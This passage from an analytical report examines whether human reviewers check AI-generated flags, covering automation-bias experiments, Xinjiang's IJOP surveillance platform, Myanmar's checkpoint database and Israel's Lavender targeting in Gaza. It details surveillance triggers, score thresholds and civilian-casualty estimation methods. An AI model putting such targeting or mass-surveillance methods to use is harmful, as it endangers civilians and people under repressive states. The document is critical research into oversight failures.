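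The gap in automation bias seems more robust, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI both help, but concede that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, since the academy selects them before it trains them. The 45% of invited cadets who took part were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit. The civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The gap persists after the model adjusts for background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. But none of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the AI teaching that cadets receive may have little to do with the gap. The result also doesn't support the earlier hump-shaped relationship with background in AI, although a model that fits a straight line to that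 variable could easily miss one.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it had not. Among the civilians, the description made almost no difference. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. In a security agency, though, the officer usually learns how reliable the software is from a superior or the supplier, and if they are wrong, an officer who adjusts to what they say will misjudge the software too.

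The survey by Kahn and colleagues also covered only errors of commission, the form of automation bias in which a person acts on bad advice. Its design could not produce errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

### Black Box Warfare: Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested decisions much closer to the ones at issue here than a survey task such as identifying pictures of planes. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI targeting system that a military uses, and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes based on intelligence from either the AI or human analysts. The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional”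 Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the two possibilities that interested the team. Personnel might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeating, without evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

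According to Shereshevsky, the gap between the AI and the human analysts disappeared when participants saw more detailed information about a proposed strike. In the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers write more cautiously that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations.

According to a reader who commented on Schneier's post, the paper's second experiment attached three pieces of source data to each scenario, and participants approved more strikes if they were men, held conservative views or felt vengeful towards the enemy. If this is right, an army can change its approval rate by choosing its reviewers, without changing the software.

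Of these experiments, this one offers the best evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey targeting software. The participants were real military personnel, and they hesitated most when it was most important to do so. But approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them is evidence of reluctance, not of good judgment, because reviewers who approve fewer strikes may still approve the wrong ones. To learn whether reviewers can catch a machine's errors, a researcher has to include some wrong recommendations, along with evidence that would let reviewers recognize them.

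The result on explanations is similarly ambiguous. An officer who sees the phone records behind a recommendation can reason about them, which she cannot do with only a score, but she may also find the recommendation more convincing. If the phone has passed from a fighter to his cousin, three pieces of data from it will agree with one another and point to the wrong man. Kahn and colleagues cite research that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. According to the same research, the designs that work best push reviewers to check a recommendation independently. A commander who wants more approvals could adopt explanations solely because they make recommendations more convincing.

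Reluctance in an experiment also seems to conflict with Israeli officers' accounts of approving human targets in about 20 seconds. Both could be true, because study participants know that researchers will read their answers, and nobody is waiting for them to clear a queue. Even real reluctance might not reduce the destruction much, because AI can propose so many targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. The AI would propose some 18,000 targets a year, and reviewers who rejected half would still approve about 9,000.

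### Reviewers who gave the advice no weight, and reviewers who could not see the fault

Some studies have found neither deference nor aversion to AI. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments from 2024 in which people in simulated battles chose whether to shoot. In one condition, software labelled the objects on the screen, as a drone operator's display might, and in the other there were no labels. The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices.

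The researchers limit this finding to straightforward situations in which people feel confident in what they can see for themselves. Failing to detect a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Still, the explanation is plausible, because somebody who can plainly see a man with a rifle does not need a label that identifies him as a person. In surveillance, an officer can seldom judge a threat by sight. She can't see from a list of phone calls that the caller is dangerous, so the AI's recommendation may be most of what she has to go on.

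In a study for the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used an ordinary one that discriminated, a fault they had no good way of seeing. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow either system, and that their supervision did not prevent the ordinary one from discriminating. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and some of the reviewers' own prejudices persisted.

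The participants worked in jobs where they make such decisions, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation. More likely, the difficulty arises because a reviewer sees one application at a time. Any single rejection of a foreign applicant can look reasonable, and the discrimination appears only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions. Operator review of security flags has the same weakness. An officer who examines one shopkeeper's file cannot tell whether the software flags the shopkeeper's ethnic group four times as often as others, but an auditor with access to all the flags could find this quickly.

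In interviews and workshops, the professionals also said that when their company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab, part of the Commission's research service, concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving reviewers feedback on their own performance and biases. The Commission wants to use the findings when it applies the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Guidance, monitoring and feedback all depend on someone in charge wanting to find the bias.

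### Why some reviewers defer and others resist

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters gave participants different tasks. Difficulty seems to matter a good deal, with people relying more on a machine when they have little else to go on. In the aircraft test, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less of the plane. The Australian participants ignored the labels on scenes that they could judge for themselves.

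High stakes, by contrast, make reviewers more wary of the AI, at least when those stakes are visible. The Israeli personnel knew how much collateral damage each strike would cause, and they were most wary when the figure was high. An officer approving people for surveillance or detention may see only a score, with no estimate of how a mistaken approval would affect the person or his family, so it would be unsafe to expect the same wariness from her.

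Accurate software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made many more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose alerts have been right for weeks has learned that checking them wastes time, so she will probably be least alert when the system is wrong. Participants in the aircraft tests could not learn this because they received feedback only in practice, before any adviser had appeared.

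When reviewers see the machine's answer may matter as much as any of these. In the aircraft tests, participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. Officers normally see a case because the software has flagged it, so they know the machine's answer before they form their own. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often real reviewers go along with a wrong flag. An agency that wanted independent judgments could mix unflagged files in with the flagged ones and show officers the evidence before the score. This would take some extra time but very little else.

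Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, to estimate the effect of each feature separately. Officers put more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, when it was precise and when humans kept some control over it. Regulation also increased their trust, particularly when it was international. The survey measured what officers say they would trust rather than what they do, but the results bear on outside oversight.

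Lushenko presents this as a way to overcome unhelpful scepticism. The extra trust may be deserved where regulators do their job, but it is a hazard where they do not. A ruler could set up an inspectorate with no access to the files, and officers using the software might then check its flags less carefully because they believed somebody else had already checked them.

The best results are less reassuring when applied to mass screening, where real suspects are rare. In the earlier illustration of ten million people, the software flagged 99,990 innocent people and 900 real suspects. If reviewers followed wrong flags as rarely as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice (8.3%), about 8,300 innocent people would stay on the list. At the civilians' rate, about 18,200 would. Even at the cadets' rate, and even if reviewers approved every real suspect, nine in ten people left on the list would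 be innocent. This comparison is rough and probably understates the reviewers' errors, because the 8.3% excludes rounds in which a cadet had made the same mistake as the machine before seeing its advice.

### Reviewers with something to lose

The people in the aircraft tests had no reason to fear either answer. The cadets earned course credit for finishing the survey whether or not they followed the AI. No commander reviewed the Israeli participants' simulated decisions or asked why a suspect had gone free. In terms of the reviewer model, these experiments measure what people believe about a flag and provide very little evidence about the consequences they face for rejecting one. Soldiers who report distrusting an algorithm in a survey may approve everything it proposes on duty while still distrusting it.

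In the experiments described here, no reviewer risked punishment for releasing somebody, had to meet a quota of approvals, or was asked to check flags on the government's political opponents. These conditions are ordinary in many security services in low-accountability states, and any of them could affect reviewers' decisions more than a few percentage points of automation bias.

The Commission's study gives a faint indication of the likely direction. Its professionals put their company's interests above their own sense of fairness, although the published accounts don't report that anyone had threatened them. Kahn and colleagues write that if standing instructions told personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the resulting errors would be the fault of the military organisation rather than of an individual's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

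An inexpensive version of the aircraft test could dock participants' pay each time they identified an enemy plane as friendly, but never for identifying a friendly plane as an enemy. Another experiment could require a written justification for every disagreement with the AI and none for agreement. These designs would show which way fear of a penalty and extra paperwork bias reviewers' decisions. They would reveal little about how strongly those pressures affect an officer who could lose her job or be jailed for wrongly clearing a suspect.

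## Surveillance AI in use: leaked files, software analysis and field reports

No experiment has yet put reviewers at risk of jail for clearing the wrong person. Officials in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, have checked flags under conditions close to that. Since late 2016 the government has held Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there in "political education" camps, up to a million people by the estimates in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) flagged many of them. It pools data on residents and sends officers the names of those who meet its criteria for suspicion.

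Outsiders know how the platform worked from leaked material dating from 2017 and 2018. Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group, obtained the phone app through which officers received their orders and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, published the China Cables, secret Communist Party documents that include four bulletins about the platform's results. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) examines a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which an anonymous source gave to Radio Free Asia.

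### What the platform collected and whom it flagged

Officers using the app had to enter a resident's height, blood type, bank account, car colour and political affiliation, among other details. The platform also took in footage from street cameras, some with face recognition, and data from "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It collected more data from petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and checkpoints. Gates at some checkpoints read identifying codes from travellers' phones, while the travellers thought they were only showing their faces and identity cards.

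Most of the triggers that Human Rights Watch found had no obvious connection with violence. Officers received alerts about people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones had dropped off the network, or who had stayed abroad "too long". The platform checked whether the person refuelling a car was its registered owner. It could also flag a resident because a relative had got a new phone number. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times on one identity card.

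It is unclear how much of this counts as artificial intelligence. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who examined the China Cables for ICIJ, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment. Sania and colleagues included it among their six systems, all chosen because they found credible evidence of machine learning or similar statistics. Human Rights Watch, which had the app's code but could not see inside the central system, thought much of the platform ran on plain conditional rules. For example, if the driver was not the vehicle's registered owner, an officer should investigate the driver.

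The code is the best evidence available, though it covers only the part of the system that officers used. If Human Rights Watch is right, the platform was unusually easy to oversee because its algorithm was not opaque. A judge could have read the rule about petrol in a minute and asked what it had to do with terrorism, and only secrecy prevented that.

### What the officers had to do

The officer received each flag as an "investigative mission" with the person's name, identity number, phone number and supposed problem. One mock example left in the code described a man who repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations" and seemed strongly religious. The officer investigated and filled in a form. For unusual electricity use, the form's menu included innocent explanations, such as new appliances, renovation or farming, and incriminating ones, such as tools with "no reasonable domestic use".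 The officer then recorded whether the police should investigate further.

Parts of this design are surprisingly good for operator review. The officer could question the person directly and record an innocent explanation, and on the electricity form had to give reasons only for taking the matter further. This reverses the rule, discussed earlier, that only a rejection needs a written report. Other forms made it harder to drop a case. When the platform picked out a car, an officer who thought it needed no further checks had to explain why.

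Officers had less room for judgment at checkpoints. When the platform recognised someone passing through, it showed the officer an instruction. The code suggests that there were three: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Alarms also went off for people the police had already released. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a detention centre. After his release he moved about freely for a week, until an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping mall. Officers at the police station advised him to keep away from public places and explained that "they update the list every day".

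Supervisors used the app to check on the officers too. It recorded their location when they submitted information and scored them on how well they completed their tasks. Human Rights Watch judged that performing poorly could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities were detaining officials they considered disloyal.

Officers sent to find out why an identity card had gone "off-grid" could choose from a menu of reasons in the app that included criminal detention and political education. The platform seems to have sometimes lost track of people whom the same government had locked up, and officers then had to find out where they were.

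### One week in June 2017

Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the four southern prefectures of Xinjiang. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), dated 25 June, lists what officials had done about them.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
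| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

ICIJ takes "education and training" to mean the camps. On that reading, officials had locked up two thirds of the people flagged within the week, or 87% if the 5,508 they were unable to detain are excluded. The bulletin has no category for people an officer visited and found harmless. The last row is what remains after subtraction, and even if officials had cleared everyone in it, that would be less than 2% of those flagged.

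In Kashgar, the prefecture with by far the most flags, officials sent 11,165 of the 16,354 people flagged to education and training, put 1,033 under surveillance and were unable to detain 4,156. These three figures add up to the total flagged there. Across the four prefectures, however, the flags add up to 200 more than the stated total, and the surveillance figures to 52 more than theirs. Clerical or translation errors could explain both discrepancies.

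Some of the 5,508 people may in effect have been cleared. The bulletin's explanations for difficult cases include people who had moved away, people who had died while somebody else kept using their documents, and public officials and university students, whom local staff found hard to handle. The leadership directed that public officials who had broken no rule should settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee, and that students should receive "criticism and education guidance". Government employees therefore had a way to answer a flag, but the bulletin contains no similar procedure for farmers.

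The orders discouraged clearing anyone. Local authorities were to choose among criminal detention, education and training, interrogation in custody, and "prevention and control", based on the number and seriousness of a person's warning tags, and release was not an option. Officers were also to enter people they found unreliable into the platform, so a visit could raise new suspicions as well as settle old ones. On the copy ICIJ obtained, Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, wrote by hand that the prefectures should examine people more intensively and report back.

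Four days later, the Xinjiang Party Committee issued *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), which describes a search through 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app. The platform narrowed these to 40,557 people with "harmful tags". The bulletin lists 3,925 unauthorised imams and 5,576 of their associates, but only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. Local officials were told to check the cases one by one and report within three days. Anyone they could not clear of suspicion was to be sent to "concentrated training".

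In the reviewer model used earlier, an officer weighs the chance that a flag is right against the consequences she would face for each possible mistake. This order does not let her do that. An officer who followed it would detain a man she thought 90% likely to be innocent, because a 10% chance of guilt still counts as suspicion.

A lack of staff does not explain such an order. At half an hour each, the 40,557 checks would have taken about 850 officials three eight-hour days, and the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households in Xinjiang since 2014.

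The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". ICIJ had linguists and other specialists examine them, and Mulvenon found that they matched every template for classified Chinese documents that he had seen. The documents are very probably genuine, but that does not prove that officials obeyed the orders in them. A camp manual in the same leak requires a weekly phone call between detainees and their families, although former detainees' accounts suggest that the camps widely ignored this rule. The counts in Bulletin No. 14 are better evidence of practice than the orders are, but prefectures had a reason to inflate them because the leadership wanted more intensity.

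London's police publish the outcomes that Bulletin No. 14 leaves out. At Wood Green, officers took no action on half of the alerts, including some confirmed matches. The comparison with Xinjiang is rough, since a London alert identifies a face on a watchlist, while a Xinjiang flag might mean only that someone had made an odd phone call. But any outsider can see from the London table that officers sometimes declined to act, and even Xinjiang's own leadership could not have learned from the Xinjiang table whether its officers ever did.

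### What a reviewer in Xinjiang could change

The best account of the reviewers' work comes from an official who helped to run the platform and spoke to Human Rights Watch in mid-2019. At first, the village committee and the police took into custody anyone the officials marked as suspicious, so reviewers had the power at least to get people detained. Later, the official and colleagues rarely marked anybody. If the system had lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. When he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

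The official said they could never have finished the checks if they had done them seriously, and did not know whether conscience or tiredness had changed their behaviour. Everyone wanted to leave, and nobody was doing the work properly.

This closely fits the reviewer model. Without time to distinguish between flags, this official seems to have switched from approving most of them to clearing most of them. Filling in the form presumably still counted as completing the task, so the scoring system would not have detected the change. If the order about eliminating suspicion was in force, these careless checks probably kept more innocent people out of the camps than careful ones would have.

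This account comes from one anonymous person, and the part about leading questions may be self-serving. The same person also admitted that once localities had quotas for arrests, officials "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards, people who fought in the street and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. A quota largely defeats operator review, even by a brave reviewer, because someone else has to be arrested in place of each person cleared.

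The Aksu spreadsheet lists the reasons officials recorded for detaining people. One woman, Ms. T, was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Other recorded reasons include being "generally untrustworthy", repeatedly switching off a phone and being born after the 1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about one detainee in ten, and about four in five of those were listed because of something a relative or associate had done. Officials alleged no act of violence in any of these entries.

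One man was sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". This is nearly the wording of Bulletin No. 20, and it is good evidence that officers in at least one part of Aksu applied the rule as written.

China's constitution requires a prosecutor's office or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part, and concluded that police and other administrative officials decided alone. The detainees had no lawyer and no hearing. Residents in general also had no formal way to find out what the platform held about them, or to correct it.

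Human Rights Watch checked whether the spreadsheet was real. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. The spreadsheet's main weakness is that it lists only people whom officials detained, so it can show that they locked people up for trivial reasons, but not how many others they looked at and let go. The interviews have a similar bias, since most are with people who had left Xinjiang, often after the police had troubled them or their families.

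### Myanmar's checkpoints

Myanmar's military, which seized power in 2021, has a cruder system, and the evidence about it is weaker. Police and soldiers check travellers against a national database that flags people wanted for arrest. Campaigners and local media call it the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, the authorities have combined identity, SIM card, bank and census records into one system. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026), drawing on a group that documents war crimes, puts the number of people targeted at about 50,000.

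Mizzima's headline describes the system as AI-powered. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* says the same and adds that it can identify people from their faces alone. But sources told reporters for Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) that officers were checking personal details against the database by hand. A passenger in that article watched a policeman enter data from identity cards into a tablet. Human Rights Myanmar's own later submission to the UN also describes officers checking identity cards against a central list. Frontier's account seems more likely, at least for roadside checks.

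Human judgment comes earlier here than in Xinjiang, because the officer chooses whom to check before the database shows whether that person is wanted. The driver's assistant on that passenger's bus told her that checking everybody would take too long, so the policeman had picked out young people from regions where the armed resistance was strong. An officer at a roadblock cannot know whether the database entry is right. Frontier Myanmar also mentions a university student whom police reportedly arrested in May 2025. She did not know that the database had listed her three years earlier as financing terrorism.

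The same kind of entry does not always lead to the same result. In BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, a civil servant who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, a mass refusal to work for the military government, describes reaching the bridge at Tachileik, on the Thai border. The immigration officer scanned his card, showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and told him he could not leave the country, but did not arrest him. An order to local administration offices that August confirmed that the authorities were using the system to catch deserters, fugitives and revolutionary activists. The officer may therefore have been taking a risk by letting him go, or the entry may only have covered travel.

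People who fear being flagged mostly have to rely on money. A teacher in Yangon who belonged to the same movement paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about US$16, to look up his record, which did not mention his membership. In BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*, a driver describes another teacher who paid for her release after soldiers searched her phone. Human Rights Myanmar reports that the military evaluates its judges by their loyalty, and that appeals under its surveillance laws go to bodies it controls. A bribe may therefore be a flagged traveller's most realistic form of appeal, but it requires money and a corrupt officer.

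The only official number is for Mandalay Region, where police arrested 1,657 people at checkpoints between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. They included alleged common criminals and deserters as well as people accused of helping the resistance. Nobody has published how many travellers were checked or how many were stopped by mistake, so the error rate is unknown. BNI gives about 1,650 arrests for March and April alone, while Human Rights Myanmar describes the 1,657 as people whose images matched the database. Both reports probably rely on the same police announcement, so they do not independently confirm the figure.

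Use of the system has since spread. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* records that officials in Yangon began using it in December 2025 to check overnight guests, whom households must register. In *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026), ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, links the military's wider surveillance to a rise in targeted arrests. The military was also using phone searches and other digital surveillance during this period, so it is hard to tell how much the system contributed to that rise.

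Most of what is known comes from the military's opponents, who have good reason to warn people loudly. The military has a reason not to dispute the warnings, because a driver who believes that a camera can recognise any face may stay at home without the army having to do anything. Since both sides gain if the public overestimates the technology, the modest description given by people who had watched the checks deserves more weight than either side's account.

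### Why some systems leak

Human Rights Myanmar thinks it "highly probable" that the military is using or developing more invasive profiling systems, because it is so secretive and has so often abused ordinary administration. That may be right, but an army that cannot build such systems could be just as secretive, and nobody outside can tell which is the case.

The Xinjiang platform became known largely because so many people had to use it. Officers carried the app on their phones, and police and party officials across the region received the bulletins, so any of them could have passed on a copy. A public procurement document from January 2020 shows the same state-owned company building a platform of the same name outside Xinjiang, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for nearly US$43 million. Human Rights Watch could not find out how the police there were using it.

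A small intelligence unit would leave fewer traces, and language models could make it even smaller. Software like the model Unit 8200 has been building to analyse intercepted conversations might one day do the checking that Xinjiang's officials skimped on. Unlike an official, it would not tire of the work, ask a farmer leading questions to keep him out of a camp, or leak a spreadsheet to a radio station.

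## Targeting AI in use: insider accounts and official replies

Most of what the public knows about the daily use of targeting software comes from Israeli soldiers who talked to reporters about the war in Gaza. The Israeli army has replied in writing, and a second newspaper has interviewed more insiders, so outsiders can compare several accounts of the same events.

Israel has an elected government, courts that sometimes rule against it, and a military justice system, so it is not a low-accountability state. But the people on its target lists had very little recourse. Gaza's residents do not vote in Israeli elections, the army did not tell them that software had scored them, and they could not appeal against an air strike.

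### From phone records to an air strike

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel. The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reprints much of the article. Lavender is software that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home.

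Human judgment enters when developers decide whom to count as a militant in the training data, long before anyone reviews a name. Human Rights Watch says the software probably used positive unlabeled learning, in which developers supply examples of known militants and the program looks for similar people among everybody else, with no confirmed examples of civilians for comparison. One source who had worked with the data scientists told +972 that the examples included civil defence workers. If so, an ordinary rescue worker's pattern of calls could raise his score, and the officer reviewing his name would have no way of knowing why.

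Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could also raise a score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. On 13 October Israel ordered all of the more than one million people in northern Gaza to leave. Those who obeyed changed address, and many probably soon changed phones too. A pattern that may have distinguished militants in peacetime would then have become common among displaced families.

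Officers also choose the score above which a person becomes a target. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but the total changed constantly with the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold. When the definition of a Hamas operative was at its broadest, the software began to propose police officers and civil defence staff as targets.

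Somebody then has to confirm that the marked person is a militant and that the phone being tracked is his. The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. did this in about 20 seconds by listening to a voice. The check would catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of that kind.

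The next judgment is how many civilians a strike will kill and whether that is too many. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes how one unit estimated the number of people at home in about 50 buildings. The unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided that by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the building showed green and went to a commander for a decision. A soldier in the unit objected that the count missed children and people whose phones had flat batteries. If 40% of residents had stayed but only half of them had a working phone, the formula would give 20% and the building would show green.

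A commander gives the final order. According to the Post, the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was.

### What the 90% figure measured

The +972 investigation reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them.

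This figure is a share of flags, so it already accounts for the base rate, and it is far better than the result in the earlier illustration of mass screening. But for 37,000 people, it means about 3,700 mistakes. If half of those were women, the check for a male voice would have removed about 1,850 names and left 1,850 men with no further procedure to clear them.

The true error rate may have been higher. A sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one, and staff checking affiliation could not foresee which phones would later change hands. The term "affiliation" is also vague. One source asked whether it covered a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or a former member.

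### The army's reply

In a written reply to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. The army rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

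The denial about AI is hard to accept because, in a 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool rated people by how likely they were to be associated with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes it was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

The statement about independent examination is more plausible, but it concerns what the directives require, whereas the officers described what they did, so both can be true. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reconciles the accounts by taking the army to be describing the software's purpose and the official procedure, and the insiders to be describing how their colleagues used it in the first weeks of a war that had begun with a massacre. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, says that lawyers and commanders did sometimes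 send proposed targets back. The simplest way for the army to answer the charge of rubber-stamping would be to say how often this happened, but its reply gives no figure.

### The dispute over review time

The 20-second figure is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it comes from B.'s account of his own work and covers only the identity check. Somebody still had to consider the civilian harm after that. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, attributes the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural and applies it to the approval of whole strikes.

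The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and found a much wider range, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet a target recommended by Lavender or the Gospel. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

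In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the original reports of seconds-long review "likely incorrect" and argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They cite Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post reporting, which supports them only in part. It is evidence against the idea that officers everywhere approved targets in seconds, but it also includes a second account of the male-only check. Very short reviews probably happened in some units and for junior targets but were not the general rule.

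The other half of the objection is stronger, and the insiders largely agree with it. They said the army approved the lists, set the limits on civilian deaths and asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. Giving an officer three minutes instead of 20 seconds to review a name does little if the officer has no duty to look at the raw intelligence.

The insiders' testimony also conflicts on dates. According to the article, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while another source said that a few weeks into the war the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, though B. spoke of "thousands".

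The army probably had enough people for a better check. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre, working around the clock. The table shows how long 300 people would take to review 37,000 names.

| Time spent on each name | Total work | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 5 days of 12 hours |
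| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 51 days of 12 hours |

Many of the 300 had other work, including work on the buildings the Gospel recommended as targets. But even 50 reviewers could have spent half an hour on every name and finished in about a month. This would have slowed the air campaign, which commanders did not want.

Even before Lavender's general approval, the Israeli army was striking quickly, hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war by its own count, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time. If every target went to one of them, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, which he thinks is too little for a diligent review. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that even a careful army doesn't need a lawyer to review every target, and that unnamed sources deserve more caution than Elliott gave them.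 Elliott answered that few of those targets could have been urgent, because no Israeli troops were inside Gaza yet.

### Why soldiers were warier in the experiment

In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when a replica targeting system recommended them than when human analysts did. The officers who described Lavender reported almost the reverse. Differences between the two settings could explain much of this discrepancy.

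The most obvious difference is that participants in the experiment could reject a strike without consequences, whereas the officers had instructions to accept what the software proposed. But obedience does not explain everything, since one source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". His superiors did want a steady supply of targets, and B. described being shouted at for more.

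Participants in the experiment grew most wary when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In Gaza, commanders had already decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable for a whole class of targets, so an officer only had to check whether a strike fell below that limit. Some wariness seems to have remained. B. said that killing over 100 civilians to reach one battalion commander "crosses some red line", but that strike went ahead.

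Experience with the software probably mattered too. B. said that he and his colleagues checked Lavender's results more thoroughly at first, and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. This fits the earlier finding that people check automation less carefully when it is consistently accurate. A soldier who first uses a system in an experiment has no such experience with it. Participants also knew whether the advice came from software, so they could be averse to it, unlike the senior commanders who read unlabelled reports in Gaza.

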